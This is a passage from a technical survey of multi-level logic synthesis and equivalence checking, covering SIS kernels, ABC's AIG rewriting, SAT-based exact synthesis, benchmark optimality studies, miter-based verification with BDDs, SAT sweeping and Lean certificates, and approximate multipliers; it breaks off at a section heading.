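Each node of a MIS or SIS network holds an OR of ANDs. The programs look for expressions that occur in several nodes, so that the circuit can compute them once. To find them quickly, they use ordinary school algebra, with AND as multiplication and OR as addition. They treat a and a' as two unrelated symbols and never use Boolean rules such as aa = a. This is enough to shorten one of Villa and colleagues' examples from 24 literals to 7:

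ae + af + ag + bce + bcf + bcg + bde + bdf + bdg = (a + b(c + d))(e + f + g)

The difficulty is choosing a divisor. MIS uses expressions called kernels as candidate divisors. To find one, it divides a formula by a cube and keeps the quotient if the quotient has at least two cubes and no literal appears in all of them. In ad + ae + bcd + j, dividing by a gives the kernel d + e, and dividing by d gives a + bc. If the kernels of several nodes share cubes, MIS can turn the shared part into a new node.

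A new node does not always save anything. Suppose it has l literals and other nodes use it n times. Writing the expression out each time costs ln literals. With the new node, the cost is l for the node itself and one for each use, so the saving is

ln − (l + n) = (l − 1)(n − 1) − 1

A five-literal expression used three times saves 7 literals, while a two-literal expression used twice saves none. SIS also uses this formula in reverse to find nodes that are not worth keeping, which it merges back into the nodes that use them.

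The number of kernels can grow exponentially with the number of cubes in a formula. *SIS* (Sentovich, Singh and colleagues, 1992) describes an alternative that considers only two-cube divisors and single cubes with two literals. It repeatedly extracts the divisor that would save the most literals and updates the savings for the others. The results were about as good as with kernels, and in many cases the method was much faster.

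Algebra misses some useful structure. If another node already computes a + b, then ad + ae + bcd + j can use it, because the formula equals (a + b)(a + c)d + ae + j. Polynomial division doesn't find this form, because a appears in both brackets and multiplying them out to a + bc requires the rule aa = a. Algebra finds nothing to factor out of the ring function from the first section, a'b' + ac + bc', because its six literals are all different. But three gates are enough to compute it if two of them can test whether inputs are equal.

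Sentovich and colleagues used algebraic methods because they knew of no Boolean method that both worked well and was practical to compute. They warn that a slight change in one node's formula can greatly change the final circuit, for better or worse. To recover some of the simplifications that algebraic methods miss, SIS then runs ESPRESSO on each node with the don't-cares that the rest of the network creates. Even in a tiny example, describing these don't-cares directly took 33 cubes in 15 variables. By translating them into the node's own inputs, SIS cut this to 7 cubes in 5 variables and found the same simplification.

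### One rewriting step in ABC

Berkeley's next major program, ABC, represents the whole circuit much more simply, as an and-inverter graph (AIG), in which every node is a two-input AND and any connection can invert its signal. An OR becomes an AND with inverted inputs and output. ABC measures size by the number of nodes and delay by the number of levels. *DAG-Aware AIG Rewriting*, by Mishchenko, Chatterjee and Brayton, describes ABC's central operation, which replaces small pieces of the graph with better ones.

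The program visits the nodes in order, starting near the inputs. For each node, it finds sets of up to four signals that determine the node's value, and works out the node's truth table for each set. With four signals, the table has 16 rows, so there are 65,536 possible functions. Grouping functions that differ only by swapping inputs or by inverting inputs or the output reduces these to 222 classes. Only about a hundred classes turned up more than once in the test circuits, and about 40 led to improvements. ABC stores ready-made circuits for the useful classes in a shared graph of about a thousand nodes.

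To choose a replacement, the program counts the nodes each change would free and the nodes it would add. A replacement frees only nodes that nothing else uses, and it can reuse nodes that already exist elsewhere in the circuit. The table shows how this works for a node that computes abc, assuming nothing else in the circuit uses bc.

| Where else the circuit uses ab and ac | Present form | Replacement | Nodes freed | Nodes added | Saving |
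|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (ab)(ac) | a(bc) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| In other gates | (ab)(ac) | a(bc) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| In other gates | a(bc) | (ab)(ac) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On its own, a(bc) is smaller than (ab)(ac), with two gates instead of three. But if the circuit already has to compute ab and ac, (ab)(ac) needs only one extra gate. The best form of a piece therefore depends on the rest of the circuit, which a table of minimum circuits for small functions can't reflect.

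The program makes the change that saves the most nodes, provided it doesn't add levels. It can also accept changes that save nothing, since these may make later savings possible. ABC's standard script makes ten passes, alternating rewriting with steps that rebalance the graph to reduce delay. Mishchenko and colleagues compared it with SIS and with MVSIS, another Berkeley program, on the MCNC benchmark. All area and delay figures are relative to those of the circuits mapped without optimization.

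| Program | Area | Delay | Time relative to ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1 |
| MVSIS | 0.91 | 1.10 | 7 |
| SIS, script for delay | 0.94 | 0.99 | about 100 |
| SIS, script for area, then speed-up | 0.94 | 0.90 | about 1,000 |

ABC produced the smallest circuits, though the SIS script that took longest to run produced faster circuits. On an encryption circuit with 76,716 AND nodes, ABC took 33 seconds and MVSIS took 17 minutes. Each rewriting step changes only a small part of the circuit, but ten passes can affect a larger part of it.

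Rewriting is still greedy, and it can stop far from the minimum. *Boolean Rewriting Strikes Back* tests a method that rewrites pieces of a circuit with several outputs, chosen to include paths that split and rejoin. On the EPFL benchmark circuits, one pass of this method did better than the best earlier AIG rewriting method, even when the earlier method was repeated until it stopped improving. Riener, Haaswijk and colleagues address the order of changes instead. Their program collects many possible replacements and records which ones conflict before choosing a compatible set.

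### Exact answers for small pieces

For a small enough function, a SAT solver can find the smallest circuit. A program writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some circuit with s gates computes the function. Some of the formula's variables describe the value of each gate for each combination of inputs, so a search for an 11-gate circuit with five inputs needs 11 × 32 = 352 variables for these values alone. If the solver finds a solution, the program can read the circuit from it. If the solver proves there is none, every circuit for the function has more than s gates.

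*SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (Kulikov, Pechenev and Slezkin, 2021) puts the practical limit for finding circuits with a SAT solver at about 12 gates. Searches for circuits of up to six gates usually took less than a minute, those for seven to twelve gates could take hours or days, and thirteen gates was almost infeasible. Proving that no circuit of a given size exists is usually much slower than finding one. For the function that tests whether the sum of four bits is divisible by 3, the solver found a seven-gate circuit in 0.2 seconds but needed 20 minutes to prove that six gates were not enough.

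Larger circuits therefore require a compromise. Kulikov and colleagues take subcircuits of about seven gates, one at a time, and use the solver to look for a smaller replacement for each. They tried this on circuits that add n separate bits and give the total in binary. The textbook design uses full adders, which add three bits with five gates, and half adders, which add two bits with two gates. For five bits it needs two full adders and a half adder, or 12 gates. Starting from this circuit, the program found one with 11 gates in 6.7 seconds, while searching from scratch took 338 seconds.

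| Bits to add | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates with full and half adders | 12 | 20 | 26 | 29 | 34 | 55 |
| Fewest gates known in 2021 | 11 | 19 | 25 | 27 | 32 | 53 |

The computer scientist Donald Knuth had already found the circuits for up to seven bits. Only one size in the table, 11 gates for five bits, was proved to be the minimum.

The 11-gate circuit also contains an 8-gate block that can be reused to add any number of bits. Evgeny Demenkov and colleagues had already found this block in 2010. It does the same job as two full adders in a row, which take 10 gates, if some pairs of bits p and q arrive as p and p ⊕ q. Each block reduces the number of bits by two, so adding n bits takes about n/2 blocks, or 4n gates. Preparing the pairs takes another n/2 gates, so the total is about 4.5n, compared with 5n for full adders.

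*Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov, 2025) extended this to bits with different place values, as in multiplication. With n input bits and m output bits, full and half adders need at most 5n − 3m gates, and the new construction needs at most 4.5n − 2m. For 131,071 bits with the same place value, the gate count fell from 655,270 to 589,751. The older method goes back to John Napier's 1617 book on calculation.

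The choice of algorithm can matter more than these savings. A conventional multiplier for 280-bit numbers shrank from 468,160 gates to 429,379. A multiplier based on Karatsuba's method, which replaces one large multiplication with three of half the size, needed 199,102 gates with the old adders and 189,657 with the new ones. Rewriting a conventional multiplier one small piece at a time is unlikely to turn it into a Karatsuba multiplier.

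Nobody knows how close 4.5n gates is to the minimum for adding n bits of equal weight. The best lower bound that Goncharov and colleagues cite is about 2.5n, from 1977, so the best known circuits could be up to about 1.8 times the minimum size. By contrast, the standard circuit for adding two n-bit numbers, which has 5n − 3 gates, has been proved optimal.

A standard method may not be optimal even after decades of study. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, December 2026) describes a proof about the Fourier transform that OpenAI released on November 24, 2026. In the standard linear-circuit model, the minimum number of operations for a transform of size n is about n√(log n), whereas the fast Fourier transform uses about n log n. The proof checker Lean has verified the result. But the model counts arithmetic operations on whole numerical values, not logic gates. In hardware,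 adding two b-bit integers takes 5b − 3 gates, or 157 for 32-bit integers, so the operation count doesn't establish the minimum number of gates for a Fourier transform.

### What the benchmark suites compare

Exact synthesis can't find the optimum for large circuits, so researchers compare programs on shared test circuits. For two-level logic, they used the Berkeley PLA test set. *Multi-level Logic Benchmarks*, by Amarú, Soeken and colleagues, traces the suites that followed for multi-level logic.

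| Suite | Contents | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| ISCAS 1985 | 10 networks without registers | The first common set of multi-level circuits |
| ISCAS 1989 | Circuits with registers | Tests of sequential circuits |
| MCNC 1991 | The ISCAS circuits and others from workshops and conferences | A single maintained collection |
| IWLS 2005 | 84 designs from public websites and earlier suites | Larger and more recent designs |
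| EPFL 2015 | 10 arithmetic circuits, 10 control circuits and 3 with more than ten million gates each | Harder circuits and a public record of the best results |

Each suite became less informative as programs improved. Amarú and colleagues call the MCNC circuits "quite outdated", though still popular in academic research. *Optimality Study of Logic Synthesis for LUT-Based FPGAs* (Cong and Minkovich, 2007) reports that developers had by then tuned almost every synthesis program to do well on them. A good score could therefore reflect this tuning.

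The IWLS 2005 circuits were large enough to show which programs no longer scaled. Several important SIS commands ran out of time on them, so Mishchenko and colleagues could compare ABC only with MVSIS. But an industrial program had optimized these circuits before their release, so differences between programs may look smaller than they would on a designer's first draft. Rudell had the same problem when he tested ESPRESSO on industrial PLAs that were already minimum.

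The EPFL suite keeps a public record of the best circuits anyone has submitted, so a new program has to compete with those instead of with whichever older program its developers choose. The workshop that hosted the IWLS and EPFL suites has also held contests, including one in 2020 that allowed approximate answers. Setting a record or winning a contest doesn't prove that a circuit is the smallest possible, and Amarú and colleagues think it quite unlikely that most benchmark circuits are optimal.

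Without a known optimum, it is also hard to tell whether an improvement is important. Cong and Minkovich point out that one program's 10 percent gain over another might be insignificant if both produce circuits more than three times too large. If both programs' circuits are within 12 percent of the minimum, the same gain removes most of the excess.

### Circuits built from a known answer

Cong and Minkovich constructed large test circuits whose best implementation they already knew. In an earlier test of this kind, programs that place components on a chip had produced wires that were, in the worst cases, 1.66 to 2.53 times as long as necessary. Within three years, researchers had reduced the average gap from the optimum on the constructed examples to about 20 percent, and one improved program had also shortened the wires on a more realistic IBM benchmark by 24 percent.

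For logic, Cong and Minkovich started with a small network of two-input gates, with five inputs and five outputs. They mapped it to an FPGA built from four-input lookup tables, each of which can compute any function of its inputs. An exact solver proved that the small network needs seven tables. The solver fails on networks of more than about 100 gates, so they built larger networks by stacking copies of the small one in layers, connected so that paths leaving one copy never meet again. They proved that the best mapping of the whole network treats each copy separately. Two layers of five copies therefore need 70 tables, and larger versions need proportionally more.

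On these circuits, called LEKO, the programs only had to map a well-structured network. They used 3 to 22 percent more tables than the optimum, and 15 percent more on average.

A second set of examples, LEKU, tested the whole synthesis process. Cong and Minkovich took the 70-table circuit, multiplied it out into a two-level formula, and broke the formula into simple gates. The expanded circuit, which had over a million gates in one version, computes the same functions, so 70 tables are still enough, though fewer might do. Over the LEKU examples, the best academic and industrial programs produced circuits that were on average about 70 times the size of the known solutions. On the largest example, they were 72 to 504 times the known size, with a mean of 256. Cong and Minkovich concluded that the programs couldn't recover the original structure and needed a more global view of the circuit.

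They were cautious about applying this result to ordinary chips. They had designed some of the small networks to be difficult for commercial programs and others to be difficult for academic ones. Any heuristic for an NP-hard problem is likely to fail on some inputs, and they did not know how often inputs like these occur in practice. Every mapping program they tried mapped an 8-bit adder and an 8 × 8 multiplier optimally.

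### Bad circuits or badly described ones

Petr Fišer and Jan Schmidt tried to find out why the programs had failed. In *The Observed Role of Structure in Logic Synthesis Examples*, they ran academic programs on several descriptions of the same 70-table function. ABC produced 72 tables from the original network, but between 27,000 and 40,000 from the million-gate description.

They then used an ABC command that first converts the circuit to a binary decision diagram, which discards the existing gates. From the same million-gate description, it produced only 102 tables, 46 percent above the known bound. Some existing programs could therefore find a reasonable structure, but only after discarding the misleading one, which rewriting in small steps had mostly kept.

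Running a two-level minimizer first could also make the multi-level result larger. ABC turned one two-level description with 18,905 cubes into 200 tables. After ESPRESSO reduced the description to 14,619 cubes, the same ABC commands produced 1,520 tables. ESPRESSO had increased the number of literals by about 14 percent, but Fišer and Schmidt thought this was too little to explain the difference.

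In *A Difficult Example Or a Badly Represented One?*, Fišer and Schmidt next examined whether misleading descriptions occur in ordinary designs. They collected 490 public circuits and gave each one a deliberately bad description, using Cong and Minkovich's method or decision diagrams with the variables in random order. If the new description was up to about eight times as large as the original, ABC could usually compensate. Beyond that, its output size grew in proportion to its input size. A bad description could therefore make many public circuits as troublesome as the LEKU examples.

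The circuits most vulnerable to this treatment, though, were originally close to the smallest descriptions that Fišer and Schmidt could find. They concluded that inputs as bad as the LEKU examples do not occur in practice, because designers usually supply a sensible structure. Synthesis programs depend on designers for this structure.

Some public circuits were exceptions, with descriptions so poor that multiplying them out made them smaller, and ABC often failed to take advantage of the smaller form. Fišer and Schmidt also mention parity predictors, which calculate whether an even or odd number of a circuit's outputs are 1, as a check for faults. Designers had flattened these circuits to try to make them smaller. This often worked, but one circuit grew from 11 tables to 298.

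The reply is convincing about the factor of 500, which mostly measures how badly a program recovers from an artificial starting point, but it doesn't show that ordinary results are near the minimum. Fišer and Schmidt compared each public circuit with the smallest description their programs could produce, and those programs may all have missed a much smaller one. The public circuits also come mainly from human designers. Logic generated by software, for example from a trained neural network, may not start with the sensible structure a designer would give it.

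### A known answer for depth

In 2017 Amarú and colleagues constructed circuits with a known number of levels instead of a known number of lookup tables. The number of levels has a simple lower bound because each gate has two inputs. An output can depend on at most two circuit inputs after one level, four after two, and 2ᵏ after k, so a function that depends on 1,024 inputs needs at least ten levels.

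A balanced tree of gates reaches this limit, but some programs can easily recognize a tree in which every input appears only once. The command that had worked on the LEKU circuits searches for this kind of structure. Amarú and colleagues therefore built two trees of random gates on the same inputs and joined their outputs with one more gate. They also checked that the combined function still depended on every input. With 1,024 inputs, the circuit has 11 levels, at most one more than necessary.

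They created a bad starting point by converting each circuit into a binary decision diagram, which has about as many levels as the circuit has inputs, and then turning the diagram back into gates. The table shows the number of levels before and after optimization by two methods, one using ABC's AND gates and the other using gates that output the majority value of three inputs. The last column gives the number of levels in the original circuit after conversion to ANDs and inverters, which adds levels because an exclusive-or takes two levels of ANDs.

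| Inputs | Starting circuit | AND-based optimization | Majority-based optimization | Original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| 64 | 126 | 45 | 39 | 12 |
| 256 | 510 | 165 | 137 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 2,046 | 1,267 | 1,182 | 19 |

Both methods made the starting circuits much shallower, but the gap to the known answer grew quickly with the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the AND-based result was 66 times as deep as the original circuit and had 269,432 nodes, compared with 3,110 in the original.

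Fišer and Schmidt's objection applies here too. The experiment began with structures that few designers would submit, and Amarú and colleagues used standard scripts without tuning them. They also reduced one of their 16-input originals to eight levels with a simple rewriting pass. Since the programs can improve a good structure, the factor of 66 measures how poorly they replace a bad one.

For ordinary designs, most of the evidence comes from later improvements. *FPGA technology mapping* (Ling, Singh and Brown, 2005) applied exact synthesis to small parts of circuits that the best available programs had already mapped, and reduced the area of some by up to 67 percent. On the IWLS 2005 circuits, which an industrial program had already optimized, one pass of ABC's rewriting removed another 14 percent of the nodes on average. Each saving proves that the earlier circuit was at least that far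 above the minimum, but it doesn't limit how much more a better method could save.

Such a limit would require a lower bound on size, which is much harder to prove than a lower bound on depth. It is easy to prove that any output that depends on 1,000 inputs needs at least 999 two-input gates, since each gate combines only two signals into one. But if the best known circuit has 100,000 gates, that bound doesn't rule out a circuit a hundred times smaller.

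## Equivalence checking of optimized circuits

Optimizers such as ESPRESSO and ABC don't guarantee a minimum, and like any large program they may contain bugs. Designers can still rely on them because a separate tool, an equivalence checker, can prove that the optimized circuit computes the same function as the original. The proof concerns only the two circuits, so the optimizer can use any search method, including random choices and rules of thumb. If a bug changes the function, the check fails. *Hardware Equivalence and Property Verification* (Jiang and Villa, 2009) describes the same division of labour, in which synthesis optimizes the circuit and verification certifies the result.

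Checking that a candidate circuit is equivalent to the original is easier in principle than finding the smallest equivalent circuit, but it can still take exponential time. Comparing the circuits gate by gate doesn't avoid this, because many different and-inverter graphs (AIGs) can represent the same function. For this reason, Backes, Matos and colleagues, in *Reviewing AIG Equivalence Checking Approaches*, call an equivalence check mandatory after rewriting.

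### The miter

Most checkers start by building a miter, which connects both circuits to the same inputs, feeds each pair of corresponding outputs into an exclusive-or gate, and combines the results with an OR. The miter outputs 1 exactly when the circuits' outputs differ, so the circuits are equivalent if it outputs 0 for every input. Researchers have since applied the same construction to two copies of a neural network.

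The section on don't-cares used a network with three gates, x = ab, y = bc and z = xy. Replacing x with a wire from a is safe and gives w = ay. Replacing y with c as well is not safe and gives v = ac. A miter can test both changes.

To put the question to a SAT solver, a program translates each gate into conditions on its signals. The gate x = ab becomes

(x' + a)(x' + b)(x + a' + b')

The first two brackets keep x at 0 unless a and b are both 1, and the third makes x equal 1 if they are. The program adds the condition that the miter outputs 1, then asks for values that meet all the conditions at once. For z and v, the solver finds the input 101, on which z is 0 and v is 1. For z and w, it finds nothing, because both ways of disagreeing lead to a contradiction:

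- Suppose z = 1 and w = 0. Then x and y are both 1, and x = 1 requires a = 1. But a and y together make w equal 1.
- Suppose z = 0 and w = 1. Then a and y are both 1, and y = 1 requires b = 1. But a and b make x equal 1, and x and y make z equal 1.

This argument covers all eight inputs without listing them. On large circuits, a solver can rule out enormous numbers of inputs the same way.

### One graph for each function

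Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, found a way to compare functions directly using binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD tests the variables one at a time, in a fixed order, until it reaches 0 or 1. A program reduces the diagram by merging identical parts and removing any test whose two branches lead to the same place. Bryant proved that each function has exactly one reduced diagram for a given variable order, so two circuits are equivalent if their reduced diagrams match.

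The two minimum covers of the ring function share no cubes, but with the variable order a, b, c they produce the same diagram. If a is 0, the output is 0 only when b and c are both 1. If a is 1, the output is 0 only when b and c are both 0. The diagram therefore needs one test of a, two of b and two of c.

Bryant used these diagrams to check arithmetic logic units, the parts of a processor that add and compare numbers. The largest unit had 927 gates, worked on 64-bit numbers and had about 2.2 × 10⁴⁰ possible inputs. Checking it took 95.8 minutes on a VAX computer that executed about a million instructions per second, and the largest diagram had 2,897 nodes. These results depended on testing the input bits in a good order, which alternated between the two numbers. Testing all the bits of one number before the other makes the diagrams grow exponentially.

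Bryant proved that, for any variable order, some output of an n-bit multiplier needs a diagram with at least 2^(n/8) nodes. The proof uses the fact that multiplying by a power of two shifts the other number. Halfway through its tests, the diagram needs a separate node for each combination of values of the bits that later tests might shift into the output, and for some output there are at least n/8 such bits. The bound is low for ordinary word sizes, but real diagrams are much larger. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* reports 40,563,945 nodes for all the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier, and growth by a factor of 2.86 for each further bit. At that rate, a 32-bit multiplier would need about 800 trillion nodes.

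### Matching points inside the circuits

Optimizers usually work in small steps, so many signals in the old circuit have an equal signal in the new one. Checkers since the 1990s have used these matches to divide the proof into small pieces. *Verification of large synthesized designs* (Brand, 1993) combined this approach with a test generator, a program that normally looks for inputs that expose manufacturing faults. In 1997, Andreas Kuehlmann and Florian Krohm published a method that finds equal signals with small BDDs and merges them. Later programs mostly use SAT solvers to prove signals equal, a method called SAT sweeping.

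A sweeping program first simulates both circuits on random inputs and groups the signals that always have the same value or always have opposite values. It then works from the inputs towards the outputs, building a small miter for each candidate pair. If the solver proves the signals are equal, the program merges them. Suppose z and w from the example lie inside larger circuits that compute z + d and w + d. Once the program merges z and w, the two OR gates have the same inputs, so it can merge the gates without another proof.

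Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues (2002), in *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification*, measured how much a brief sweep with BDDs reduces the work of a SAT search. For one output of a processor design, with 1,322 gates in the original and 2,782 in the new version, the search backed out of about 2.4 million dead ends without the sweep and only 87 after a sweep with BDDs of up to 16 nodes. On a circuit with 55,096 gates, their combined program took 246 seconds, compared with 8.3 hours for the older method of sweeping with BDDs alone. Most of the 488 processor circuits they tested, which had up to about 100,000 gates, took no more than some tens of seconds.

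Checkers also save work by treating an internal signal as a free input, but this can produce false alarms. If x and y in the example were free, the values a = 0, x = 1 and y = 1 would make z differ from w. But x is ab, so it can't be 1 when a is 0. Substituting ab for x removes this alarm but leaves another, with a = 1, b = 0 and y = 1. The difference disappears only after the checker also substitutes bc for y. These impossible combinations are called satisfiability don't-cares.

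In *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (2006), Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues added ABC's rewriting to the process. Rewriting can merge (ab)c with a(bc) without calling the solver, and a single pass solved one industrial problem that had gone unsolved for hours. They tested the new checker on 18 miters with 33,543 to 223,480 AND nodes. It took between 11 and 93 seconds on a 1.6 GHz laptop, while a SAT solver working on the whole miter failed to finish 14 of them in half an hour. They had sized each miter to take about a minute to solve, so the comparison with the plain solver is more informative than the times.

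When the signals in a candidate pair differ, the solver returns an input that gives them different values. The program simulates this counterexample on the whole miter, which often separates other pairs too. Mishchenko and colleagues also simulated inputs that differ from the counterexample in one bit. On four test circuits, this reduced the number of solver calls that ended in a counterexample by 45 percent on average.

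Optimizers can use counterexamples in the same way. After the input 101 rules out ac as a replacement for z, simulating the other candidates on 101 immediately rules out every one that also outputs 1. Designers also use counterexamples for debugging, because each one is a specific input on which the new circuit fails.

### When the circuits share little

The ring's two minimum covers show how sweeping can fail. Suppose each circuit computes its three cubes and ORs them together one at a time. No cube or partial OR in one circuit equals any in the other or its complement, so sweeping can't merge anything before the outputs. This hardly matters with three inputs, but on a large circuit the solver would have to solve the whole problem at once. Mishchenko and colleagues left miters with few or no internal matches to future work.

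Arithmetic circuits are also hard to check because they contain long chains of exclusive-or gates. The output of such a chain is unknown until every input is fixed, so a SAT solver can rule out little at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, report that modern solvers could not prove in 12 hours that the middle outputs of two 16-bit multipliers agree. Exact simulation, which evaluates all 2³² inputs by storing each signal as a long string of bits, proved it in four minutes.

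Exact simulation has the opposite weakness, because each added input doubles the length of the strings. In one industrial circuit, simulation proved ten pairs of signals in at most 132 seconds each, while the solver ran for an hour on each without an answer. On 16 other pairs, most with 40 or more inputs, the solver took less than a hundredth of a second and simulation failed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore built a checker that chooses between the two methods based on how many exclusive-or chains surround a pair. On 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, their checker solved 23 more than ABC's checker and was over 100 times faster on 30 percent of them.

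### Multipliers in 2025 and 2026

Beame and Liew (2019) called it a "notorious open problem" to verify many kinds of multiplier without exponential growth in the number of bits. The most successful methods use ordinary algebra. They treat signals as the numbers 0 and 1, so ab is a product, a' is 1 − a, and the exclusive-or of a and b is a + b − 2ab. A half adder has the carry c = ab and the sum bit s = a + b − 2ab. Its specification is 2c + s = a + b, and substituting the gates gives

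2ab + (a + b − 2ab) = a + b

To verify a whole multiplier, a program starts with an expression for the output number minus the product of the two input numbers. It then replaces each gate's output with an expression in that gate's inputs, working from the circuit's outputs back to its inputs. If everything cancels to zero, the circuit multiplies correctly.

Optimization can break up the adders whose terms would otherwise cancel, which makes the intermediate expressions enormous. *ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) combines algebra with equivalence checking rather than using algebra alone. It first uses algebra to verify a library of unoptimized multipliers. A neural network then predicts how the designer built the optimized multiplier, and a checker compares that multiplier with a library circuit of the predicted kind. The neural network doesn't need to be reliable, because a wrong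 prediction can waste time but can't make a faulty circuit pass.

They tested 64 multiplier designs at each of two sizes, after optimizing them with two different ABC scripts. The table shows how many each program verified within an hour and 8 GB of memory.

| Program | 64-bit, first script | 64-bit, second script | 128-bit, first script | 128-bit, second script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMulet 2.2 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
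| RevSCA-2.0 | 26 | 54 | 26 | 44 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 52 | 55 | 39 | 45 |
| ReVEAL | 64 | 64 | 64 | 63 |

ReVEAL took 174 seconds on average, compared with 936 for DynPhaseOrderOpt. ReVEAL's speed depends on finding a reference with a similar structure. For one optimized 64-bit multiplier, checking against a reference of the same design took 3 seconds. Other references computed the same function, but the check took between 3 seconds and 85 minutes when they had a different adder in the last stage, and it timed out when they added up the partial products differently.

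The checker detected faulty multipliers in 0.05 seconds on average. But Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues kept only faults that random simulation could expose, so this doesn't show how quickly the checker would find a rare error such as the Pentium's.

### Proofs that another program can check

Checkers can have bugs too. In these tests, RevSCA-2.0 reported nine correct multipliers as faulty. That kind of mistake wastes a designer's time, but passing a faulty circuit could let a faulty chip into production. ABC's checker uses the same kind of rewriting as its optimizer, so one bug could affect both. Mishchenko and colleagues compared the checker's answers with outside solvers' where they could.

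A more general safeguard is a proof certificate. The solver records each condition it derives, along with the earlier conditions that imply it, until it reaches a contradiction. For z and w, the record would contain the two short arguments given above. A much simpler program can then check every step without searching. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers specialized for miters. These solvers group signals by simulation, log such proofs, and return "unknown" when they can't complete one.

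Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026) point out in *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* that a valid certificate may still be about the wrong circuit. The multiplier checker AMulet2 replaces a complicated final adder with a simple one, uses a SAT solver to prove the two adders equivalent, and verifies the rest by algebra, with a separate certificate for each part. But AMulet2 also translates the circuit into polynomials, and an error in that translation would produce a correct proof about a different circuit. AMulet2's original miter also compared the two adders in isolation, without checking that the new one had the same connections to the rest of the multiplier.

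Kaufmann and Saccomani closed these gaps with the proof checker Lean. Lean reads the circuit file, itself derives what the algebra and the SAT solver need to prove, and checks both certificates against that. This produces a single theorem that the circuit in the file multiplies correctly. They also applied the method to TalisMan2, which guesses equations between signals and proves each one with a SAT solver. A single theorem may use as many as 16,997 of these equations.

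All 192 designs in a standard collection of 64-bit multipliers were certified with both tools, and Lean took less than seven minutes on each. Checking an AMulet2 certificate took a median of 13 times as long as producing it. This success does not extend to heavily optimized multipliers, of which AMulet 2.2 verified only 22 out of 256 in the ReVEAL tests.

The theorem still relies on the code that reads the file, on the list of which inputs belong to which number, and on Lean's compiler, which runs the final check. Kaufmann and Saccomani tried running the check without the compiler, using only Lean's small core program. It handled a one-bit multiplier in six seconds but used more than 40 GB of memory on a two-bit one.

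### Don't-cares and the reference

If the optimizer has used external don't-cares, the two circuits may differ on inputs that never arrive. The checker then needs a function D that is 1 on the allowed inputs, and has to prove that

D · (z ⊕ v) = 0

v = ac differs from z only on input 101, so it passes this check if 101 never arrives. Kuehlmann and colleagues keep D separate from the miter because most random simulation would be wasted if few inputs were allowed. Their program uses the SAT solver to generate allowed inputs and can merge signals that differ only on excluded inputs.

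Observability don't-cares complicate the search for internal matches. In the example, the designer can replace x with a, but simulation would not pair them because they differ on inputs 100 and 101. *An Efficient Filter-based Approach for Combinational Verification* (Jain, 2000) describes a verification procedure with a separate stage for such cases.

The check takes D and the reference circuit as given. Kunz's *State-of-the-Art in Equivalence Checking* lists checking the specification itself as a separate verification task. For a multiplier, the reference can be the equation for multiplication, which is much easier to trust than thousands of gates. Most control logic has no such equation, so the reference is whatever description the designer wrote.

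Whether an equivalence check would have caught the error in the Pentium's division table depends on the reference used. If a script dropped the missing entries, as Intel said, comparing the PLA with the table from before the script ran would have exposed the error. But the pattern of missing entries suggests that the engineers put the boundary in the wrong place. In that case, their own table was wrong, and a PLA that reproduced it exactly would have passed.

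## Approximate circuits and error budgets

An equivalence checker rejects a circuit that gives a wrong output on even one allowed input, but some products don't need that standard. A viewer won't notice if a few pixels in a photograph are slightly too dark, and an image classifier can usually tolerate small arithmetic errors. In 2008 D. Shin and S. K. Gupta published a way to redesign arithmetic units for error-tolerant applications, and other designers soon began to accept wrong outputs on purpose, mainly to save power.

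Some engineers lowered a chip's supply voltage without slowing its clock, so signals sometimes arrived too late. Scarabottolo, Ansaloni and colleagues warn in *Approximate Logic Synthesis* that the resulting errors can be uncontrollably large. Changing the function the circuit computes instead lets the designer decide which outputs will be wrong.

### A multiplier that returns 7 for 3 × 3

In 2011 Kulkarni, Gupta and Ercegovac, in *Trading Accuracy for Power with an Underdesigned Multiplier Architecture*, changed one entry in the truth table of a two-bit multiplier. Of its 16 products, only 3 × 3 = 9, or 1001 in binary, needs a fourth output bit. Their block returns 7, or 111, instead. If one number has the binary digits ab and the other cd, the outputs are:

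| Value of the output bit | Exact block | Approximate block |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | abcd | none |
| 4 | ac(bd)' | ac |
| 2 | ad ⊕ bc | ad + bc |
| 1 | bd | bd |

The approximate block needs five two-input gates and no exclusive-or, and it takes up about half the area of the exact one.

To build a larger multiplier, the designer splits each number into two-bit digits, multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, and adds the shifted results exactly. The answer is wrong whenever both numbers contain the digit 3. For two random k-digit numbers, this happens with probability (1 − 0.75ᵏ)². The answer is at most 2/9 (about 22 percent) too low, because each block's product is at most 2/9 too low.

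| Bits in each number | Wrong answers | Mean relative error | Average saving in dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.25% | 1.39% | 45.4% |
| 4 | 19% | 2.60% | 36.3% |
| 8 | 46% | 3.25% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 81% | 3.32% | 31.8% |

The 16-bit multiplier gives the wrong product four times out of five, but it is usually off by only a few percent. Kulkarni and colleagues measured the savings against multipliers that a commercial program had optimized to use less power.

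The percentage of power saved is smaller for a whole chip than for its multipliers alone, because the chip also does other work. Total power fell by 18.3 percent in a signal filter and 14.0 percent in a Fourier transform circuit, but only 1.5 percent in a small processor.

Sharpening an image with the multiplier gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 20.4 decibels, so the signal had about 100 times the power of the error. Lowering the voltage instead gave only 9.2 decibels and saved less power. For JPEG compression, software can also save power by computing fewer coefficients. The approximate multiplier still used less power than this method for the same picture quality, but its advantage was much smaller than the table suggests.

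### Three measures of error

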